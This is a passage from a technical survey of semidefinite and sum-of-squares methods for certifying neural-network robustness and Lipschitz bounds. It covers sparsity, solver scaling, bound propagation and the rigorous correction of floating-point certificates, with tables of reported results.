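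Term sparsity shrinks the matrices by grouping monomials instead of variables. It links two monomials if their product appears in the problem or is a perfect square, and sets the matrix entries between unconnected groups to zero. For the polynomial $1+x^4+y^4+x^2y^2-xy$, the six monomials up to degree 2 fall into the groups $\{x,y\}$ and $\{1,x^2,xy,y^2\}$, so a 2 × 2 block and a 4 × 4 block replace the 6 × 6 matrix. Discarding entries can weaken the bound on a constrained problem, but repeating the construction with the newly linked monomials restores some of those entries. CS-TSSOS, the method in Newton and Papachristodoulou's experiments, combines this process with cliques.

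The order-2 theorem of Azuma and colleagues is about a sparse relaxation of this sort. Its single neurons and pairs share no variables, so their certificates can be added together, and the size of the largest matrix depends on the largest group, not the whole network.

### Experiments on verification

Newton and Papachristodoulou start from the Positivstellensatz, a theorem that allows products of several inequalities, but their sparse program uses no such products, so its certificates have Putinar's form. They compared four programs on networks with random Gaussian weights: DeepSDP, their earlier polynomial method without sparsity, and the sparse method with multipliers that were either quadratic or of the lowest possible degree. They enlarged the networks until solving took more than 1,000 seconds on a computer with four cores and 16 GB of memory.

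With two neurons per layer, the sparse method with the lowest-degree multipliers scaled better with depth than DeepSDP. Quadratic multipliers made it slower than DeepSDP but faster than the version without sparsity. With eight neurons per layer, DeepSDP was fast on shallow networks but fell behind on deep ones, while the sparse method with quadratic multipliers became slow at small depths. At a fixed depth of 100 layers, the method without sparsity exceeded the time limit once the width passed two neurons per layer.

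The tightness experiment used a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and eight layers of eight neurons, and both inputs ranged from 5 to 15. Quadratic multipliers gave bounds close to the true output set and much tighter than DeepSDP's. The lowest-degree multipliers were as accurate as DeepSDP, which is expected because the two programs use nearly the same quadratic inequalities.

The tightness result comes from one random network and appears only as a plot, without numbers. Another experiment used a larger sigmoid network, with ten layers of 50 neurons, but its outputs all converged to nearly a single point, and the only comparison was with interval propagation. The paper leaves trained networks to future work. The experiments do support the narrower claim that order 2 can remove most of the relaxation gap on narrow ReLU networks, and that exploiting sparsity keeps the computation feasible.

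### Adding selected blocks of order 2

Chen and colleagues propose a sublevel hierarchy between orders 1 and 2. It keeps the order-1 relaxation and adds order-2 moment and localising matrices for small subsets of variables. The user chooses the size of the subsets, called the level, and their number per constraint, called the depth. An order-2 moment matrix for eight variables is $45 \times 45$, however large the network is. The chain of ReLUs shows how this can work, since its certificate needed order 2 only for $\{x,y_1\}$.

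No known rule finds the best subsets. Chen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two graph-partitioning problems at four settings each, and picking subsets at random gave the tightest bound in four of the eight cases.

They then tested networks with random weights, one hidden layer, and as many inputs as neurons, bounding the output in one task and the network's Lipschitz constant in the other. The table compares order 1 with the largest sublevel program, which has level 8 and depth 1. The reference value is the true maximum where they knew it and otherwise the largest lower bound they found, so the real gaps may be smaller than the table shows.

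| Task and neurons | Input range | Reference | Order 1 | Level 8 | Seconds, order 1 | Seconds, level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 5 | ±10 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Output, 50 | ±10 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 69.92 | 82 | 333 |
| Output, 50 | ±0.1 | 0.614 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 106 | 206 |
| Lipschitz, 5 | ±10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| Lipschitz, 40 | ±10 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.78 | 33 | 334 |
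| Lipschitz, 40 | ±0.1 | 5.02 | 7.30 | 7.07 | 144 | 254 |

The method removes most of the gap for 5 neurons but very little of it for 50. In the output task, the cliques of the small network contain five inputs and one neuron, so a subset can cover a whole clique and the program becomes the full sparse relaxation of order 2. A neuron in the larger network has 50 inputs, and multiplying its equation by a polynomial in eight variables creates products that none of the small blocks contain. This probably explains why the extra multipliers help so little there.

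Chen and colleagues conclude that small input ranges are harder. The sublevel program improves the bound less for these ranges, but in the output task the remaining relative gap is smaller at ±0.1 than at ±10 for nine of the ten network sizes. Their order-1 program has no bounds on the neuron outputs, so adding the products from the previous section might close some of the gap with less computation. Chen and colleagues describe large trained networks as an open challenge.

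### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant proves robustness around every input at once. For a differentiable network with one output, the constant is the largest size of the gradient, measured in the norm dual to the one for inputs. By the chain rule, a network $f(x)=c^T\phi(Ax+b)$ has the gradient $A^T\mathrm{diag}(s)\,c$, where $s$ contains the slopes of the activation functions. If the slopes always lie between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is at most

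$$\max\{\,t^TA^T\mathrm{diag}(s)\,c\;:\;0\le s_i\le 1,\ \|t\|\le 1\,\}.$$

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduces LiPopt, a method for solving such problems. The polynomial's degree equals the number of weight matrices. When the size of an input change is measured by its largest coordinate, the constraints restrict each variable to an interval, and rescaling turns the feasible set into the cube $[0,1]^n$.

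LiPopt replaces sums of squares with a certificate due to Krivine, which writes $\lambda-p$ as a nonnegative weighted sum of products of the factors $x_j$ and $1-x_j$. The weights are found by linear programming, which can handle much larger problems than semidefinite programming. Unlike sums of squares, this certificate cannot prove an exact bound when the maximum is attained only inside the cube. For example, $x(1-x)$ has its maximum of $\tfrac14$ at $x=\tfrac12$, where every product of $x$ and $1-x$ is positive, so no nonnegative weighted sum of these products, whatever its degree, can equal $\tfrac14-x(1-x)=(x-\tfrac12)^2$. The gradient polynomial largely avoids this problem because it is linear in each variable separately and so attains its maximum at a corner of the cube.

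The linear programs are also large. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the degree-2 certificate has about 1.5 million weights and the degree-3 certificate has more than 900 million. Latorre and colleagues reduce the number of weights by using one clique for each neuron in the last hidden layer, containing that neuron and everything that feeds into it. Convolutional and pruned networks benefit most, since each of their neurons takes input from only a few others. In experiments with random weights and with trained digit classifiers, LiPopt gave tighter estimates for this norm than the existing methods in the comparison. However, *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* reports that the degree-3 program ran out of memory on a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons.

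Treating the slopes as free variables also loses information. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ has the derivative $s_1+s_2$, so free slopes give the bound 2. But the first neuron is on only for $x>0$ and the second only for $x<-1$, and the true constant is 1. Chen and colleagues keep the connection by including the input and requiring, for each neuron with pre-activation $z_i$,

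$$s_i(s_i-1)=0,\qquad (s_i-\tfrac12)\,z_i\ge 0 .$$

The slope is then 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. In the example, no $x$ allows both slopes to be 1, so the exact value of the polynomial problem is 1. This version also applies to ReLU, which LiPopt's derivation excludes because ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The Lipschitz rows of the table come from this version.

### Which activation functions the hierarchy describes exactly

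A hierarchy converges to the network's true maximum only if its polynomial equations and inequalities describe exactly the combinations of input and neuron values that the network can produce. Such constraints exist for every activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, including ReLU, leaky ReLU, the absolute value and clipping to an interval. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) covers binary networks, where the equation $y^2=1$ restricts a neuron to the values 1 and $-1$.

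Polynomial equations and inequalities can also describe some smooth activation functions exactly. The conditions $y(y-z)=1$ and $y\ge 0$ describe $y=\tfrac12(z+\sqrt{z^2+4})$, a rounded version of ReLU. With an extra variable $q\ge 0$, the equations $q^2=1+z^2$ and $yq=z$ describe the S-shaped curve $y=z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* proposes activation functions of this type that resemble softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and the hyperbolic tangent, so a designer can choose the activation with verification in mind.

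The exact description does not require layers. In an equilibrium network, the hidden vector $y$ is the solution of $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wy+Ux+b)$ rather than the result of a fixed number of steps. Monotone equilibrium networks restrict $W$ so that exactly one solution exists. The usual three ReLU conditions, with $Wy+Ux+b$ as the input, describe that solution exactly. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) uses these conditions to build semidefinite programs that certify robustness, bound the Lipschitz constant and enclose the outputs in an ellipsoid. The paper reports better results than the existing methods for these networks.

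Polynomial inequalities cannot describe $\tanh$ or the sigmoid exactly. For these activations, the hierarchy's bound therefore converges to the largest output that the chosen inequalities allow, which can be larger than the network's true maximum.

Higher degrees can still help with these functions if they are applied to one neuron at a time. Khalife and colleagues use sums of squares to prove their fitted quadratic inequalities. The problem has only two variables, so a high order requires little computation. For a curve such as $\tanh$, they replace the function with polynomial approximations, widen each by a bound on its error, and prove the inequality on the widened set. The program for the whole network stays at order 1.

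## Solving the program for larger networks

DeepSDP was slow even on small networks. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on random networks with ten inputs, it took 0.82 seconds on average with one hidden layer and 164.63 seconds with five, about 200 times as long. They used a general-purpose interior-point solver, and most of the computing time goes to one linear system that such a solver sets up at every step.

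### One step of an interior-point solver

Collect all $p$ unknowns of DeepSDP, including $d$, in a vector $\theta$ and write the DeepSDP matrix as $M(\theta)=M_0+\sum_i\theta_iA_i$. An interior-point solver replaces the constraint $M(\theta)\preceq 0$ with a penalty that grows without limit as the matrix approaches the edge of the permitted set:

$$\text{minimise}\quad d-\mu\log\det\bigl(-M(\theta)\bigr).$$

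Similar terms keep the nonnegative multipliers positive. The solver starts with a large $\mu$, solves the problem approximately, then reduces $\mu$ and continues from there. For the first toy problem, maximising $x$ subject to $4-x^2\ge 0$, the minimiser is $d=\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+4}$ with $\lambda=d/8$. The bound $d$ falls from 3.24 at $\mu=1$ to 2.10 at $\mu=0.1$ and 2.01 at $\mu=0.01$.

Each step approximates the penalised objective by a quadratic function and moves towards its minimum. To find the direction, the solver must solve $p$ linear equations in $p$ unknowns, whose coefficient matrix $H$ has the entries

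$$H_{ij}=\mu\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(M^{-1}A_iM^{-1}A_j\bigr),$$

apart from extra diagonal terms for the sign conditions. $H$ usually has few zeros even if every $A_i$ has many. Storing it takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and solving the system takes time proportional to $p^3$. Most modern solvers also update the lifted matrix $G$, but their linear system has the same size.

The amount of computation therefore depends on how many equations the solver has to handle. The digit classifier, for example, has 784 input pixels and 300 hidden neurons.

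| Formulation | Equations | Memory for $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers for the box and single neurons | 1,685 | 23 MB |
| The same with all pairwise slope constraints | 46,535 | 17 GB |
| One equation per distinct matrix entry | 589,155 | 2.8 TB |

The last row applies when the modelling software introduces a new matrix variable and sets it equal to $-M(\theta)$ entry by entry. The number of equations then grows with the square of the number of neurons $n$, which gives the $O(n^6)$ time and $O(n^4)$ memory that Dathathri and colleagues quote for interior-point methods. They estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

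This count probably explains why Xue and colleagues could often solve DeepSDP more than ten times faster by converting it to its dual before passing it to the solver MOSEK. The speedup puzzled them because MOSEK works on a program and its dual together. For one of their networks, with four inputs and 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, the matrix has 117,855 distinct entries, but the program has only about 2,000 multipliers. Without the conversion, MOSEK sometimes ran out of memory on this network, on a machine with 692 GB.

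### Splitting the matrix along the layers

In a deep network, most entries of the DeepSDP matrix are zero if no constraint links distant layers. A neuron's own constraints involve only its layer and the one before, so the nonzero blocks lie on or next to the diagonal, except for those in the last row and column, which correspond to the constant 1.

The certificate for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le 1$ on $[-1,1]$ already has this pattern, because its entry for $x$ times the constant is zero. It splits into two overlapping blocks, one for $(x,y)$ and one for $(y,1)$:

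$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-2&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-1&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&-1&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both blocks are negative semidefinite, so their sum is too. Whether such a splitting always exists depends on the graph that has one vertex per row and an edge for every entry that may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. A matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices that each occupy one clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other by edges. The counterpart for the lifted matrix is the completion theorem mentioned earlier, which lets $G$ be split into one block for each pair of adjacent layers, as in the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues.

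For a half-space specification, each clique consists of two adjacent layers and the constant. Replacing the large matrix inequality with one inequality per clique then gives an equivalent program.

Xue and colleagues also allow specifications that contain products of the input and output, such as $\|f(x)-x\|\le r$. These products link the first layer to the last hidden layer, which closes the chain into a ring, so the graph is no longer chordal. They restore chordality by adding the last hidden layer to every clique, and they prove that the resulting program is equivalent to DeepSDP. A second decomposition removes the last hidden layer from most of the cliques. They conjecture that this also loses no accuracy, since they saw no loss in experiments.

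Those experiments could not have revealed a loss. They bounded one output coordinate and the amplification factor $\kappa$ in $\|f(x)\|\le\kappa\|x\|$, and neither specification contains a product of input and output. The chain is then chordal without any additions, so the theorem already guarantees that the second decomposition is exact. The conjecture remains open for specifications that do contain such products. (The printed formula also splits the final clique, which would remove the products between the last two hidden layers. That clique has to stay whole.)

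Pairwise slope constraints within one layer fit into the existing cliques. A constraint between neurons in layers 1 and 5, however, creates products among layers 0, 1, 4 and 5, and coupling all pairs fills the whole matrix, so it can't be split. But in the DeepSDP tests, only the constraints between layers tightened the bound. Coupling only neighbouring layers would be a compromise, with cliques of three layers instead of two.

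Xue and colleagues tested the decompositions on their pole-balancing networks, chaining copies of a network to predict several time steps. With 30 copies, the network has 120 hidden layers of 40 neurons. The full matrix then has 4,805 rows, while a matrix for two adjacent layers and the constant has 81. The second decomposition was the fastest method on the deep networks. On shallow networks, the undivided program was faster after conversion to its dual, and it beat the first decomposition in nearly all tests with 40-neuron layers.

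The method does not help with wide layers. For the digit classifier with 784 input pixels, the first clique has 885 rows, compared with 1,085 in the full matrix.

### One program for all classes

A classifier with 100 classes needs 99 semidefinite programs per image if each rival class has its own. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They introduce a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival class $j$, with $\beta_j\in\{0,1\}$ and $\sum_j\beta_j=1$, and maximise

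$$\sum_j\beta_j\,\bigl(f_j(x)-f_\star(x)\bigr),$$

where $f_\star$ is the score of the correct class. The maximum picks the most dangerous rival, so it equals the largest of the separate maxima. The semidefinite relaxation allows fractional values of $\beta_j$, and added inequalities limit the resulting loss.

They also shrink the program by removing always-active neurons, writing each one as an affine function of earlier layers. The substitution creates products between distant layers, which the split matrix does not contain. They replace those products with linear bounds, which makes the program weaker.

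The table compares their method with the layer-based method of Batten and colleagues and the version of it by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio that adds products of constraints. Both older methods solve one program per rival class. All three methods ran on a 64-core machine. The times are averages per image over all classes, but in the last row the older methods ran on only one image.

| Network and input radius | Correctly classified images | One program for all classes | One per class | One per class, added products |
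|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 × 100 neurons, 0.026 | 96 | 25 certified, 5,896 s | 41 certified, 559 s | 41 certified, 3,699 s |
| Digits, 9 × 200 neurons, 0.015 | 100 | 71 certified, 5,054 s | 56 certified, 906 s | 56 certified, 12,184 s |
| Photos, 100 classes, 0.001 | 139 | 121 certified, 2,091 s | 72,136 s | 92,776 s |

With ten classes, the layer-based method is by far the fastest, and it also certifies more images on the smaller network. Boyer and colleagues attribute their lower certification rate on that network to the removal of active neurons. With 100 classes, their single program is about 35 times as fast. However, the photo classifier labeled only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

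The added products certified no additional images in these tests, although the text reports that they improve the rate. The tested version used only 10% of the available products, while the single program used either 60% or all of them. The single program's higher rate on the 9 × 200 network may therefore come from the extra constraints rather than from combining the classes.

### Minimising an eigenvalue

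Dathathri and colleagues avoid the linear system. They first rescale every input and neuron output so that its known bounds become $-1$ and $1$. For given multipliers $\theta$, the Lagrangian is then $q(\theta)+\tfrac12v^T\Omega(\theta)v$, where $v$ contains the rescaled variables and the constant 1. Both $q$ and the matrix $\Omega$ are affine in $\theta$.

Choose a nonnegative number $\kappa_i$ for each entry of $v$. If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-\Omega$ is positive semidefinite, then

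$$v^T\Omega v\le\sum_i\kappa_iv_i^2\le\sum_i\kappa_i ,$$

because no entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in size. If the matrix has a negative smallest eigenvalue $m$, adding $-m$ to every $\kappa_i$ makes it positive semidefinite. Therefore

$$c^Tf(x)\le q(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\bigl(\kappa_i+\max(0,-m)\bigr)$$

for every choice of nonnegative $\theta$ and $\kappa$. The semidefinite constraint has disappeared. Only sign conditions remain, and the algorithm enforces them by setting negative entries to zero after each step.

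The neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ shows how this works without any rescaling. Use only the ReLU equation, with multiplier $\lambda$, and set $\kappa=(1,0,1)$. The matrix is

$$\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-\Omega=\begin{bmatrix}1&-\lambda&0\\-\lambda&2\lambda&-1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the matrix is the earlier certificate with its signs reversed. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the bound is exactly 1. At $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the smallest eigenvalue is about $-0.118$, and the bound is looser but still valid at 1.177.

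The algorithm improves the multipliers using the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, from which it computes how that eigenvalue changes with each multiplier. The Lanczos method approximates this eigenvector from products of the matrix with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass in training, and the matrix never has to be stored. Memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the whole computation runs on the graphics processors used for training. On a large convolutional network, an iteration took 0.2 seconds. An exact eigenvalue computation, used only for the final bound, took 5 minutes.

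The next table shows results on 500 test images per network. Each percentage is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, or that a method certifies. The radius is 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for photos.

| Network | Activations | Survive an attack | First-order method | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | about 1,000 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
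| Digits, convolutional | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Photos, convolutional | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Photos, larger convolutional | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The first network is the adversarially trained classifier from 2018, on which the interior-point solver had certified 82% of inputs. The improvement comes mainly from tighter pre-activation bounds. On a small sample with matching settings, the first-order method's bounds were slightly worse than the interior-point solver's, as expected, since the two methods solve equivalent programs and the first-order method stops early.

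The method took up to 15 minutes for each fully connected instance and up to 3 hours for each convolutional one on a single P100 graphics processor. It could in principle handle much larger networks, but its bounds become loose. The last row already has a gap of 31 percentage points between attack and certificate, and Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap widen further in larger networks. The obstacle is then loose bounds rather than memory, and a faster solver alone would not close the part of the gap that comes from the relaxation.

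The method also accepts quadratic specifications. It certified limits on the squared error of images from a network that generates digits from a short code and has about 10,000 activations. These limits held for changes to the code about 50 times as large as those interval propagation could handle.

### Storing a factor of the lifted matrix

Low-rank methods solve the Shor relaxation by writing the lifted matrix as $G=VV^T$, where $V$ has one row per variable and $r$ columns, and optimising over $V$. The rows of $V$ are the vectors from the earlier geometric picture, and $G$ is automatically positive semidefinite. By a standard result, some optimal $G$ has a rank $r$ such that $r(r+1)/2$ is at most the number of constraints. The digit classifier has 1,685 constraints, so 57 columns are enough. $V$ then has 61,845 entries, about a tenth of the 589,155 distinct entries in $G$.

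As in the two-column method described earlier, the problem in $V$ is not convex, so the solver has to prove that its solution is globally optimal. It computes the solution's multipliers and forms the DeepSDP matrix from them. If that matrix is negative semidefinite, the multipliers prove that the solution is globally optimal.

The neuron on $[-5,1]$ shows the check rejecting a solution. With a single column, all the vectors are collinear and the solver can reach only actual runs of the network. The best one is $x=y=1$ with value 1, although the relaxation's maximum is 1.125. At this point, the optimality conditions force $\gamma=\tfrac16$, $\lambda=1+\nu$, $\eta=0$ and $d=1$, which gives

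$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac13&1+\nu&-\tfrac23-\nu\\1+\nu&-2-2\nu&1+\nu\\-\tfrac23-\nu&1+\nu&-\tfrac13\end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,0,-1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\tfrac13+\nu$, which is positive for every permitted $\nu$, so the multipliers are not a valid certificate. The solver can continue by adding a small multiple of this eigenvector to $V$ as a second column, which lets the objective rise above 1, towards 1.125.

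Chiu and Zhang applied a low-rank method to neural networks in 2023. *SDP-CROWN* compares it with other methods on a small digit classifier, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. The method certified 53% of 200 images, against an upper bound of 54% obtained by attacking the network, and took 0.3 hours per image. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and the comparison has no results for it on the other eight networks.

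### Semidefinite bounds inside linear bound propagation

The fastest verifiers work one layer at a time instead of solving a program for the whole network. They bound $c^T\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ from above by a linear function $g^Tz+h$, substitute $z=Wx+b$, and repeat until only a linear function of the input remains. These linear bounds usually come from the triangle relaxation.

*SDP-CROWN* keeps this procedure but computes a better constant $h$ when the pre-activations lie in a ball with centre $\hat z$ and radius $\rho$. Attach one multiplier $\lambda>0$ to the ball inequality. Each neuron can then be maximised separately, once for $z_i\ge 0$ and once for $z_i\le 0$, and the result is

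$$h=\tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda\bigl(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|^2\bigr)+\frac1\lambda\sum_i\max\{c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\ g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\ 0\}^2\Bigr).$$

For the earlier example of 100 neurons with separate inputs and an input vector of length at most 1, the triangles give the linear function $\tfrac12\sum_iz_i+50$. With the best $\lambda$, the new formula gives $\tfrac12\sum_iz_i+5$. The first term has a maximum of 5 in both, so the bound falls from 55 to 10, which is the exact maximum.

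On the network where the low-rank solver certified 53% of images, the new method certified 32.5%, at 2.5 seconds per image. It therefore loses much of the tightness of the full semidefinite program, but it can handle larger networks. On a photo classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% in 73 seconds, while the same kind of propagation without the new constant certified 2.5%. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants alone certified 47.5% in about a second. All these networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours both this multiplication and the new method.

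On other networks the method is weaker. A weight matrix turns and stretches a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and the method encloses this in another ellipsoid whose axes follow the coordinates. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted set. This leads to a condition of the form

$$\sigma I\succeq W^T\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W ,$$

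which would normally require a semidefinite solver. They replace it with a test on row sums: no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest sum of a diagonal entry and the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Rescaling the rows can tighten the test. The earlier method used the cruder condition $\sigma\ge\|W\|^2\max_i\lambda_i$. For $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ and $\lambda=(1,0.01)$, the row sums require $\sigma\ge 1$, which is exact, while the cruder condition requires $\sigma\ge 100$.

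The table gives certified percentages and average times per image for four of their 14 networks. The first two were trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

| Network and Euclidean radius | Survive an attack | Earlier method | Tilted sets | Tilted sets, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 1.0 | 50.5% | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| Photos, 65,000 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (38.5 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14.3 s) |
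| Digits, convolutional, 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| Photos, convolutional, 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) |

Chiu and colleagues do not compare their method with any solver of the full semidefinite program, but the first row conflicts with the low-rank result. Their attack leaves at most 50.5% of images certifiable, while the low-rank solver reportedly certified 53%. They say they kept the earlier networks, radii and settings, and three other methods have identical rates in both papers. If the images are also the same, at least five of the 200 were both certified and successfully attacked, so one of the two results must be wrong.

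Bound propagation also leads in competitions. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2025 contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which can involve very many subproblems, so the time per bound matters more than it does for a single certificate. Zhou and colleagues tighten the bounds for a batch of subproblems in 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations. A semidefinite program that takes minutes could replace such a bound only if it removed very many subproblems.

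## Turning a solver's approximate answer into a proof

Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, which usually keeps about 16 significant digits, and they stop once the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. A "feasible" result therefore means that the multipliers nearly satisfy the DeepSDP inequality, but the theorem requires them to satisfy it exactly.

Ueda and colleagues found that the solver MOSEK left equality constraints unsatisfied by an amount they write as "10e-6". They also note that one of its settings may let it accept a matrix with negative eigenvalues as positive semidefinite. They preferred SDPA, whose source code they could inspect, because it enforces the semidefinite constraints strictly. A DeepSDP certificate would still not be exact, because a solver can keep its matrix variable $Z$ positive definite throughout and yet satisfy the equation $Z=-M(\theta)$, which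 ties $Z$ to the multipliers, only approximately.

### How a small violation certifies a false claim

Take the neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ with the multipliers $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$, which proved $y\le 1$. If $d$ is 0.999 instead of 1, the matrix becomes

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-2&1\\0&1&-0.998\end{bmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of the certificate's matrix is about 0.00067, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept the certificate, although the claim $y\le 0.999$ is false at $x=1$.

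Here the error in the bound is about as small as the tolerance, but it can be larger. A semidefinite program is ill-posed if arbitrarily small changes to its data can make it or its dual infeasible. Jansson (2007) explains in *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* that a tiny change in such a program's data can move the optimal value arbitrarily far while the solver's stopping conditions look almost the same.

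Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example from program verification. A loop starts with two numbers satisfying $x_1^2+x_2^2\le 1.5^2$. Each pass replaces $x_1$ with $x_1x_2$ and then $x_2$ with minus the new $x_1$. The solver returned the polynomial

$$1+2.46x_1^2+2.46x_2^2-5\cdot10^{-7}x_1^4-2.46x_1^2x_2^2-5\cdot10^{-7}x_2^4$$

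as one that stays nonnegative however often the loop runs. But from $x_1=x_2=1.06$, three passes bring its value to about $-2.4$.

### Correcting the bound

A short calculation after the solver has finished can turn its output into a valid bound:

1. Set every multiplier that has the wrong sign to zero. A solver may return $\nu_i=-10^{-9}$, for example, where the theorem requires $\nu_i\ge 0$.
2. Rebuild the matrix $M$ from the network's weights and these multipliers in interval arithmetic. This stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds the lower limits down and the upper limits up, so the true value always lies between them.
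3. Compute a number $\delta$ that is at least the largest eigenvalue of $M$, again allowing for rounding.
4. If $\delta\le 0$, the bound $d$ is proved. Otherwise, replace $d$ with a slightly larger number.

To find that number, let $v$ be the stacked vector of the input, all the neuron outputs and the constant 1 from an actual run of the network. Let $R$ be an upper bound on the sum of the squares of the inputs and neuron outputs, so that $\|v\|^2\le 1+R$. Then

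$$v^TMv\le\delta\|v\|^2\le\delta(1+R).$$

By the argument that proved the DeepSDP theorem, $v^TMv$ is at least $2(c^Tf(x)-d)$, and therefore

$$c^Tf(x)\le d+\frac{\delta(1+R)}{2}\qquad\text{for every }x\in X .$$

The false certificate above has $R=2$, because $|x|$ and $|y|$ are at most 1. With $\delta=0.000668$, the corrected bound is $0.999+0.001002=1.000002$, which is true and almost exact.

The argument uses only the signs of the multipliers and the value of $\delta$, so the bound is valid even when the multipliers are poor, although it is then weak.

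The constraints also have to be valid. If a program uses pre-activation bounds, they must be computed with outward rounding too. Otherwise a rounding error could cause a neuron to be labeled always active when its pre-activation can fall slightly below zero. The program would then impose $y=z$ even though it fails for some inputs, and the correction does not cover that error.

### How large the correction is

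Interval propagation bounds the size of each input and neuron output, and these bounds give a value for $R$. Suppose the digit classifier with 784 pixels and 300 neurons has pixel values of at most 1 and neuron outputs of at most 10. Then $R=784+300\cdot100=30{,}784$. An eigenvalue bound of $\delta=10^{-6}$ adds about 0.015 to the bound, and $\delta=10^{-9}$ adds about 0.000015.

Ueda and colleagues' limits on the trace of the lifted matrix also bound $R$. They need no intermediate bounds, but they are looser. For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, they give $R=51$, while interval propagation gives 26 and the true maximum of $x^2+y^2$ is 25. But the trace limits apply to every feasible lifted matrix as well as to actual runs, so a number corrected with them also bounds the value of the Shor relaxation.

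Jansson, Chaykin and Keil prove a similar result for semidefinite programs in general in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. Their correction is the product of the eigenvalue violation, the side length of the matrix and an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of any feasible lifted matrix. If the trace provides that bound, the side length is unnecessary, and omitting it makes the correction for the digit classifier 1,085 times smaller.

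They tested their method on 85 problems from SDPLIB, a standard collection of semidefinite programs, and obtained a rigorous bound of this kind for every one. In the median case, this took 4.5% of the solver's running time. By an earlier count, 32 of the problems were ill-posed, but the solver issued warnings for only five of these, so a run without warnings is weak evidence that the answer is right.

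The correction also works without strict feasibility on the Shor side. *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems* (Jansson, 2005) replaces that condition with a bound on the size of the solutions. A network with a bounded input set always has such a bound, so the method still applies to deep networks whose lifted program has almost no interior. For these networks, the solver may return worse multipliers, but $\delta$ accounts for the error.

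### Why an approximate lifted matrix proves nothing

The lifted matrix $G$ cannot replace the multipliers, even if it satisfies every condition exactly. A safety proof needs an upper bound on the relaxation's maximum, and a feasible $G$ gives only a lower bound, $\mathrm{tr}(CG)$. For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, the run with $x=y=0$ gives a feasible $G$ with value 0, which does not limit how large the output can become.

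If $G$ is only approximately feasible, even the lower bound is uncertain. Jansson and colleagues show this with a 3 × 3 minimisation problem whose exact optimal value is 9. The solver's approximate matrix had a value of 8.90, which is lower than any feasible matrix can reach. The multipliers from the same run gave a valid lower bound of 8.999.

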